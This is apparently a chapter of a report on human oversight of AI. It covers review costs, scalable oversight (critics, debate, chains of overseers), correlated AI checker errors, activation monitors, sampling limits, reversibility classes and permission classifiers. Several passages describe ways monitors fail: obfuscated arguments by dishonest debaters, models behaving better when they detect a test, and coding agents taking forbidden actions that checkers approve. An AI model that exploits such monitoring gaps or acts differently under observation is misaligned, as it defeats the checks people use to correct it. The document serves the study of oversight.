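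Harder work is only sometimes harder for people to check. The Riemann hypothesis is vastly harder to prove than most theorems, but the difficulty is in finding a proof, which a proof assistant's kernel can check. People then need to read only the statement of the theorem to know what has been proved. With software, people have more to check as the program has to do more things. Harder questions about a company's strategy are usually harder to judge as well, because the difficulty is in knowing what a good answer would look like.

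People can also choose work that is easier to check. Many websites let users add bold text and links to their comments but not raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to be sure that a given piece of HTML is harmless. Users can do less as a result, but the websites don't have to judge whether their HTML is safe. A company can make the same trade with AI by asking for a plain program instead of a clever one, or by insisting on a proof. The product will often be slower or less capable, so the company needs a reason to accept it.

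## Can AI help people check AI?

A proof checker can do much of the checking in mathematics, but most other work has no equivalent tool. Researchers hope AI can help people check that work. One system might point out another's mistakes, argue against it in front of a person, or check a more capable system that people couldn't check unaided. If these methods, known as scalable oversight, work, people could keep reviewing AI long after they would otherwise lack the time or knowledge to do so.

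### Less time per decision

AI assistance can be useful even for work that people could judge unaided, because it can help them judge it just as well in less time. According to *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, this is the main use of scalable oversight.

In the invoice example, a five-minute check cost $5 and saved only $2 once the AI's error rate had fallen to 0.5%. Suppose a second AI marks the figures most likely to be wrong, so that a check takes one minute and costs $1. If the reviewer still catches 80% of errors, the check still saves $2 and is worthwhile again. The company would need about 21 reviewers instead of 104 to check 10,000 invoices a day.

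The reviewer might also trust the marks and stop looking elsewhere. If the reviewer catches fewer than 40% of errors, even the one-minute check isn't worth doing. Assistance makes review more worthwhile only if it cuts review time by a larger factor than it cuts the detection rate.

If more capable models learn as much from fewer examples, developers could spend longer on each judgement they use in training. That would help the people who train a model, but not a reviewer who must approve its actions while it works.

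### Critiques that point to errors

The simplest assistant is a critic, an AI that reads another system's output and lists what looks wrong. This approach relies on confirming a fault, which is usually easier than finding one. OpenAI built a critic for code, CriticGPT, in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

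An AI critic that reports more real faults also tends to report more false ones. Suppose a critic raises ten suspicions about a change to a program, two of them are real, and a programmer needs six minutes to check each one. The programmer finds two bugs in an hour. If another critic raises forty suspicions and three are real, finding the third bug takes another three hours. The extra time may be worthwhile for pacemaker software but not for a program that displays a company's lunch menu.

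### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI writes the change and another looks for faults. The second AI claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a code library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number, which takes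 a minute, instead of reading the whole change.

Debate works because the opponent chooses which part of an argument the judge examines. If each round halved the disputed part, 20 rounds would narrow a million steps to one. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle NP problems, whose right answers come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues proved that the same judge can settle PSPACE problems by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains every NP problem and, most computer scientists believe, many harder ones.

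Real debaters aren't perfect, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw no one can locate. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 difficult steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. If they challenge a step at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise the judge sees a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. Such arguments arose on their own in experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020.

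An earlier proposal avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. But the AI that wrote the program would then have to explain every piece of it in advance, which gives up much of the saving.

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Alice can't show that any of Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this on average with little more computing power than Alice.

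Some true arguments also lose. Suppose all 100 steps of Alice's argument are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance and treats them as independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. To win, Alice would have to show that 99% should have been 100%, a very fine distinction for a human judge. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. Software with many overlapping tests might provide one, because doubts about a few tests would not undermine the case for the program.

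When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. In terms of the break-even condition, this means more false alarms but fewer missed faults. That tradeoff is sensible for a change to a power station's controls, but it could make the method expensive for everyday work.

An early version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the present authors found and fixed the mistake. The corrected theorem still treats people's answers to the final, small questions as the standard of truth, so it does not correct the error if the judge looks up the wrong version number.

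### Chains of overseers

Another idea is to use AI that people already trust to oversee a slightly more capable system, which then helps oversee the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a chain would succeed. They treat oversight as a game and give each side an Elo rating, the measure of strength that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the rating of the system it oversees is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

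1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same Elo rating as the AI it checks has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven. In a chain of oversight, every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

A system also has a general rating for its overall ability, which can differ from its rating in the game because some games favour the overseer. Suppose the system people ultimately want to oversee is 400 points ahead of today's trusted overseer in general ability, but the two have equal ratings in the game. Suppose also that each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game, for both overseers and the systems they oversee.

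One step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer first checks a system halfway between itself and the final system in general ability. This halfway system is 200 points weaker in the game than the final one, so the overseer wins 76% of the time. The halfway system then becomes the overseer. It is 200 points stronger at overseeing than the first overseer, so it also wins 76% of the time. The chance that both steps succeed is 58%.

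If the final system starts 400 points ahead in the game, the halfway system is 200 points ahead of its overseer, and each of the two steps succeeds only 24% of the time.

| Chance that the whole chain succeeds | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer and final system level in the game | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| Final system 400 points ahead in the game | 9% | 6% | 3% |

A chain can increase an advantage the overseer already has in the game, but it makes matters worse when the overseer starts too far behind. Even when the overseer starts with an advantage, adding steps soon stops helping because each one is another chance to fail.

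Engels and colleagues estimated ratings by having language models play four games against one another. With a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of steps, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for inspecting code and 9.4% for a role-played war game. The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More encouragingly, judges did better as their general ability rose, while debaters became no harder to judge as theirs did.

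These rates are far below what people demand of other dangerous technology. The United States, for example, limits the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to one in 10,000 a year. Engels and colleagues also show how failures add up if a single one is permanent. With a 58% chance of success in each round, people would have about a 19% chance of getting through three rounds, and control would have a half-life of about 1.3 rounds. With a 99.9% chance, the half-life would be nearly 700 rounds. Catalini and colleagues wrote of a half-life for human review but didn't model one. This calculation shows how strongly that half-life depends on the reliability of each check.

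The results don't predict how well people could oversee current systems. The games were simple, the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and researchers told the models to act as adversaries. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a system that wrongly passed one check might then approve others like itself.

### Do people judge better with help?

Debates and chains start with human judgement, so it matters what happens when people get help from an AI that may be wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on this in *Confirmation bias*. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned an AI that they knew was right most of the time, and answered again.

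The participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the AI's first guess, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. The arguments made no significant difference overall. They did improve accuracy when the AI's guess was wrong, probably because participants who read them moved less towards the AI's guess in general, which also lowers accuracy when the guess is right.

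In the second experiment, participants researched online whether long answers from GPT-4 were correct, and half received research guidance from GPT-4. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer's confidence after researching an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

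An earlier, more hopeful study found that people talking to an AI did better than either the AI or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suggest that participants simply answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the others. On factual questions, those who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to be right. This way of combining knowledge is useful today, but it stops working once the AI knows everything the person does.

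Jain and colleagues had more success when they tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. However, people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

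Some kinds of help raised accuracy further. The researchers tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the sentences it was unsure about. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better if the AI's verdict, which they weren't shown, was right (79.3% instead of 71.3%) and no worse if it was wrong. This kind of help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. A one-round debate between two versions of the AI made no difference, and people may have ignored it.

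The gain took roughly 100 hours of people's time, because each of the 280 sentences needed five or six ratings and people completed about 15 ratings an hour. The combination got about 69 more sentences right than the AI alone, so each additional correct sentence took about an hour and a half of work. At the invoice reviewer's rate of $60 an hour, that is worth doing only if a wrong verdict costs more than about $90.

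Later, when the raters had more practice, individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at first. Showing them the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Some weaker raters may have dropped out, but the improvement counts against the assumption by Catalini and colleagues that people learn nothing from reviewing. Employers also can't assume that a form of assistance that helps at first will keep helping.

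### Help that leads people to the AI's mistakes

The gains have been harder to repeat on other kinds of work. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with an AI's on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of all questions, but the AI's confidence gave little indication of which ones.

  

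Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. On the questions where the AI was least sure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than rejecting wrong ones. Splitting a question into parts helped with long documents and fact-finding but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being honest.

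In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was safe. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items. Always choosing correctly between the people's answer and the AI's would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the methods tested could reliably make that choice.

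The majority vote of three people was right on about 36% of the items that the AI got wrong when they had no help, but on only about 21% when they had help, whether they saw several possible answers or worked through smaller questions. With help, they did better on items that the AI got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the reviewers had become much worse at correcting the AI, which is what they are there to do. The study wasn't designed to prove that the help caused the change, but the pattern matches the experiments on automation bias.

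### Do AI checkers miss the same errors?

If people add so little, an employer might use a second AI as the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But the second AI doesn't help when it makes the same mistake as the system it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It also found that AI judges give higher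 marks to models that resemble them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

How much harm this does depends on the checkers' accuracy as well as on how similar their errors are. Suppose two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

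where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5% and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If the correlation is 0.3, both accept about 2.5%. Five times as many false claims then get through, but that is still only a quarter of what the first model would let through alone. Correlated errors make an AI checker much less valuable than it appears without making it worthless. Measurements like these could replace the penalty that Catalini and colleagues assumed.

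A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In tests of 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Pairing models from different families made little practical difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore consider how accurate a checker is before considering who made it. In these tests, the models judged the same ready-made claims, and errors could overlap more when one model judges what another has written.

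Adding more AI checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even two different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, and that using more expensive versions didn't remove the correlation. Some of this correlation may reflect disagreement among the people whose ratings defined the right answers.

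An AI's mistakes overlap less with people's mistakes than with another AI's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models and 0.41 between those of people and a model. A person can therefore give a more useful second opinion than another AI of similar accuracy, if they form it before the AI influences them.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

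A checker can also look for evidence inside the model. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

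At each step of its work, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one AI to describe these numbers in ordinary words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have preserved much of the information in them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers used this method to find cases where the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its written output didn't mention this.

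The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Reading activations doesn't guarantee an independent opinion either. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims from models' activations instead of their answers, two models jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, down from 13.3%. The improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, because the errors were at least as correlated as before. If two models have learned the same falsehood, reading their activations won't correct it. Reading activations is more promising when a model has information it doesn't reveal, as with the suspected test.

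### What is left for people to do?

If AI does most of the checking, people decide what it should look for, measure how well it does and investigate its failures. Overseeing the checking in this way can take much less work than reviewing every output, but it still depends on people being able to find out what is true.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each AI judge's errors against known answers, separately for each model it judges. Suppose the invoice company wants 100 real errors to test its checker on. At an error rate of 0.5%, people would have to examine about 20,000 invoices to find them, even if they caught every error. At five minutes each, that would take 1,667 hours and cost $100,000. If the checker then caught 80 of the 100, its true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%.

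That is expensive for a single test, but reviewing all 10,000 invoices a day would cost as much every two days. The cost of testing depends on how often the company changes its AI or its work, not on how many invoices it processes, so the same test would still be enough if the volume doubled. This answers the worry that output will outgrow the supply of reviewers.

AI checkers are a weaker answer to the worry that work will become too complex for people to review. To test a checker, people need examples with known errors. They can tell whether an invoice is right, but they can't know which ten-year investment plans are wrong until the results come in. They would have to test the checker on easier work and hope that it does as well on harder work. Gorbett and colleagues found a reason for caution when they trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both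 accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of material, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

An auditor can catch some errors by AI checkers without knowing the right answers. For example, the auditor can ask a checker whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A checker that answers yes both times must be wrong once. If two checkers both do this, they share an error. But the test can't detect a wrong answer that both checkers give consistently, and training checkers to avoid contradictions could leave only errors of that kind.

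People also remain the authority on what they want. Jain and colleagues expect this to matter even if AI becomes better at everything else, because people's values change and new situations arise. An AI might learn to predict what a panel of people would decide, but someone would have to compare its predictions with real panels' decisions to know whether they were accurate.

Auditing an AI checker takes much the same skill as reviewing outputs, but may give people less chance to practise it. If an AI gets 0.5% of a company's invoices wrong and the checker catches 80% of those, about one approved invoice in 1,000 is faulty. An auditor who reads approved invoices will therefore see errors more rarely than someone who reviews all the AI's invoices, and may be more likely to miss them. Planted errors would help keep the auditor alert, but the company would still need people who know the work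 well enough to recognise mistakes no one planted.

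## Can people review only a sample, or only the actions that matter most?

People may not need to check everything if they check the right things. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving every action becomes impossible as agents take on longer chains of work, so people should decide at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. People can also check a random sample of outputs to estimate how often the AI goes wrong.

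### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the invoice company checks n invoices at random and finds no errors. If a share p of all its invoices were faulty, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the highest error rate it can't rule out is about

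p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier figure of 240 clean checks for a rate below 1.25%. The rule assumes the reviewer catches every fault. If the reviewer catches only a fraction q of them, a check reveals a fault with probability p·q, so the limit rises to 3/(n·q).

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed if reviewers catch every fault | If they catch half | If they catch 13.6% |
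|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 2.2 million |

The last column uses the detection rate of the testers who approved Claude Code's commands. If each check costs $5 and takes five minutes, 3,000 checks cost $15,000. The 300,000 checks cost $1.5 million and would take one person more than 12 years.

As with the test of an AI checker, the number of invoices people need to check doesn't depend on how many the company processes. But if the company wants to limit the absolute number of errors, as Naito recommends where mistakes are severe, the sample has to grow as fast as the volume. To stay below ten faulty invoices a day, the company needs an error rate under 1 in 1,000 if it processes 10,000 invoices a day, and under 1 in 10,000 if it processes 100,000.

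A clean sample also goes out of date when the model changes. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements once agents have shown they are reliable. At 100 checks a day, the company needs 30 working days to complete 3,000. If its supplier replaces the model every month, the company will have to start again before it finishes.

### Why samples miss rare disasters

Checking a sample stops only the errors in that sample. If a company checks 1% of its invoices, about 99% of the faulty ones still get through, so the main benefit is what the company learns. This works well for frequent, minor errors. At an error rate of 2%, 500 checks would cover about ten faulty invoices, perhaps enough to show that most of them come from foreign suppliers. But if an error occurs once in 100,000 payments and is large enough to bankrupt the company, reviewers probably won't see one until the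 damage is done.

Safety tests before release have the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much people learn when they try to provoke harmful behaviour and fail. About 300 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100. Clean trials help much less in telling whether a model does harm once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. A run of 520, the size of one well-known test set, lowers the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 23%. Kaur concludes that these tests suit common harms, and that the rarest catastrophic ones need other evidence.

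The rule of three also assumes that errors don't depend on whether anyone is checking. An AI that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test, and Kaur points out that thousands of clean trials may then show little more than how it behaves when it detects one. Sampling finished work without warning reduces this problem, but it doesn't protect against a system that needs to do harm only once. A 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing that action, and even if the sample includes it, the action has already taken effect.

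### Sorting actions by whether people can undo them

Selective review concentrates on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out rules for automating software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". In the break-even condition, the loss L from a reversible mistake is the cost of undoing it plus any harm done in the meantime.

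Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Placing an order that the firm can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
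| Hard to recover | Changing who can log in to a system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Publishing a customer list | Never act alone |

Reviewing only the actions that matter most could greatly reduce the number of checks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 to review, which one person could do in a day at five minutes each. However, the 0.8% is an AI model's estimate, and nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. A firm would also need to review some reversible actions, such as switching off a hospital's computers for an hour.

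People can easily overestimate what they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then restored the saved copy after someone else had changed another paragraph. This erased the other person's work in all four test files. Merging the versions kept that work, but when both edits were to the same line, a person had to decide. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone had since added. Restoring a backup also can't make a secret private again after an outsider has read it.

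People can disagree about how to classify a tool. Sufi rated 148 tools with the help of an AI's suggestions, and the ratings matched the project's draft classes for only 75. Nearly all the others were higher than the draft. The mismatch shows that a tool's name isn't enough to tell whether its effects are reversible, though one reviewer's ratings can't establish which classes were right.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

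A person who approves a plan makes one decision about many steps, and can judge whether the plan as a whole is what they wanted. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they seem to give plans more thought. But approving a plan restricts the agent only if the plan states the limits that matter.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a request leaves out limits on what an agent may do. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. The researchers ran 128 such tasks on three coding agents, each with an AI checker that approves or blocks actions. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that the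 answer key didn't allow.

The researchers then added a statement of the agent's limits, for example that it may delete only files in a certain environment that belong to a certain person and project. They submitted the same actions to the checkers again, with and without the statement.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, without and with the statement | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the statement |
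|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A stronger checker model did not reliably help. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the earlier runs, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so even a stronger checker had no access to the rule.

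These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's study, where the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the commands here were ordinary ones aimed at the wrong files. A minute spent stating limits may therefore prevent more harm than an hour spent approving commands. But the experiment shows the best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, while a real user may not think of a rule until an agent has broken it.

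### Passing doubtful cases to a person

An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent asks a person when its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more cautious default, in which fixed rules block some actions and allow others, and a person decides on the rest.

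Escalation can make review worthwhile again after an AI has improved. At an error rate of 0.5%, 50 of the 10,000 invoices that the invoice company processes each day are faulty, and checking all 10,000 costs more than it saves. Suppose a sorting program flags 500 invoices, including 40 of the faulty ones. About one in 12 flagged invoices is faulty, compared with one in 200 overall, so a $5 check of a flagged invoice prevents $32 of harm on average. Reviewers are also less likely to miss errors they see often.

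The company must decide how readily to flag actions. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A second, slower stage rechecked the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. If people replaced the second stage, they could catch some of the cases it wrongly clears, but they would have to review 850 false alarms for every 10,000 ordinary actions, instead of the 40 that remain after the second stage.

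If an AI refers actions to a human only when it is unsure, reviewers will miss the mistakes it makes confidently. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can recognize to some extent when it needs help. But Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

People who see only the hardest cases also lose practice at ordinary ones. One remedy in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is to reserve a share of all decisions for people, to keep them engaged and skilled.

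### The cases nobody sees

When people review only some cases, something must select which ones they see. If a system flags 500 of 10,000 invoices, the reviewers may check those 500 very well and never learn that ten of the other 9,500 were faulty.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that checking only the flagged cases, no matter how many, cannot put a useful limit on what the sorter missed. Two companies could flag the same invoices, while one let through no faulty invoices and the other let through hundreds. Reviewers at both companies would see the same invoices, so they couldn't tell from those which company had missed the faulty ones.

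The company therefore has to sample the invoices that the sorter let through. If every sampled invoice is correct, about 550 checks are enough to be 95% sure that fewer than 50 of the 9,500 are faulty. Being equally sure that fewer than five are faulty takes about 4,300 checks. To be 95% sure that none are, the company must check 95% of them, so selective review no longer saves much work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no cleverer method can do much better when none of the invoices are faulty.

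*TensorBound* (2026), a study of a type of bug in AI software, shows how such an audit works. An initial screen excluded most of the collected records, and people then checked 600 of the exclusions. They found that 596 (99.3%) were right, but the four errors implied that the screen had missed about 45 bugs in all.

Claude Code's sorter starts with fixed rules that let reading files and editing files inside the project skip the classifier. The edits are exempt because users can review them later through version control, which records every change. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which many actions that changed something bypassed the classifier. If users never look at the record, those actions go unchecked.

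### How people supervise agents once they have experience

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows that many people move away from step-by-step approval on their own. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Over the same kind of period, users began to interrupt more often, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

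Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. The pattern is weaker evidence that experienced users prevent more harm. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

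People were also less involved in more complex work. In data from other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic calls these figures upper bounds because the model that classified the actions sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also argues against laws that would require approval of every action, because it says they would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if such laws didn't pass, but the low detection rate in its tester study supports its argument.

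### Buying time for slow checks

Other designs limit what an AI can do before anyone has checked its work. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can write and run programs without reaching real data or the internet. The agent may take thousands of actions there, and a person needs to check only what leaves the sandbox. Sandboxes need upkeep because somebody must configure each new ability. Anthropic also notes that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation, so an agent can't pay a supplier from inside a sandbox.

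In a staged release, a company first gives a new system a small share of the work. Suppose new software corrupts 1% of payments, the company makes 10,000 payments a day, and suppliers take a week to complain. The software would corrupt 700 payments before the first complaints arrive if it handled all of them, but only seven if it handled 1% of them. Starting small also delays full release, because at 100 payments a day the company must wait 30 days to collect the 3,000 clean results that rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

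A delay before an action takes effect gives reviewers time to stop it. For example, a company could hold every payment for a day, but this only helps if someone checks the payments before they go out.

Automatic stops can halt an agent even when no person has noticed a problem. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. This protects against an agent that keeps trying to get past a refusal, but not against a harmful action that the classifier approves the first time.

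All these measures work only if the fault shows up before the delay or trial ends. A month-long trial can reveal corrupted payments, but not that a pension fund's investment strategy will fail in 20 years.

### A cap on how much work agents do

Catalini and colleagues propose limiting the total instead. In their model, a share (1 − τ)(1 − s) of agents' work is both misaligned and unverified, where τ is alignment and s is the share that people verify. To keep the harm from such work within a tolerated amount X, the volume of agents' work must be at most

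X / ((1 − τ)(1 − s))

With X = 1, τ = 0.9 and s = 0.8, 2% of the work is both misaligned and unverified, so the cap is 50. If s falls to 0.6, that share doubles to 4% and the cap drops to 25. Raising τ to 0.95 through better alignment would bring the cap back to 50.

Under the formula, if the volume doubled from 50 units to 100 and alignment did not improve, people would have to verify 90% of the work instead of 80% to keep harm from rising. Their workload would grow from 40 units to 90. If the volume doubled again, they would have to verify 95%, or 190 units. Review would have to grow faster than the agents' output, whereas the argument for transience predicts the opposite.

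The formula also treats verified work as harmless. In the first example, if reviewers catch only half of the misaligned work they see, 6% of all the work does harm, and the true cap is about 17 instead of 50. But the formula also treats all unverified work as equally dangerous, so a company that verifies its most dangerous work first could safely exceed the cap. The biggest obstacle to using the formula is that nobody knows how to measure τ for a real system. For now, it is more useful for showing which way the limit should move than for setting one.

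### Is a person still in the loop?

Only some of these designs keep a human in the loop. A person who must approve each irreversible action is in the loop for those actions, and a person who approves a plan is in the loop for the plan but not its steps. A user who watches and interrupts is on the loop. Random samples, sandboxes, automatic stops and caps put people over the loop. For frequent, reversible work, being over the loop is often enough, and it uses a reviewer's time far better than reading every command.

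Some tasks fit none of these designs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. Software that defends a hospital's network may have seconds to decide whether to disconnect a machine that seems to be under attack. No one can approve that decision in time, and if the machine is keeping a patient alive, reconnecting it later may not undo the harm. People can set rules beforehand, such as never disconnecting certain machines, but an attack might then spread through those machines.

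A reviewer may have plenty of time to study an AI's ten-year investment plan and still be unable to tell whether it is good. There is only one plan, so sampling is impossible, and a short trial wouldn't show how it ends. A company can ask for a plan that commits less money at first or is easier to abandon. If it can't get one, it must either trust the AI's judgement or leave the decision to people who may be no better at predicting the result.

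## Will anyone pay for human review once skipping it is cheaper?

A company may know how to check its AI's work and still decide not to pay for the checking. The argument that human review is temporary relies on the assumption that organisations deploy AI without adequate checking because competitors gain by not waiting. How often organisations do this depends largely on who bears the loss when an unchecked output is wrong, and courts, insurers and regulators can change who bears it.

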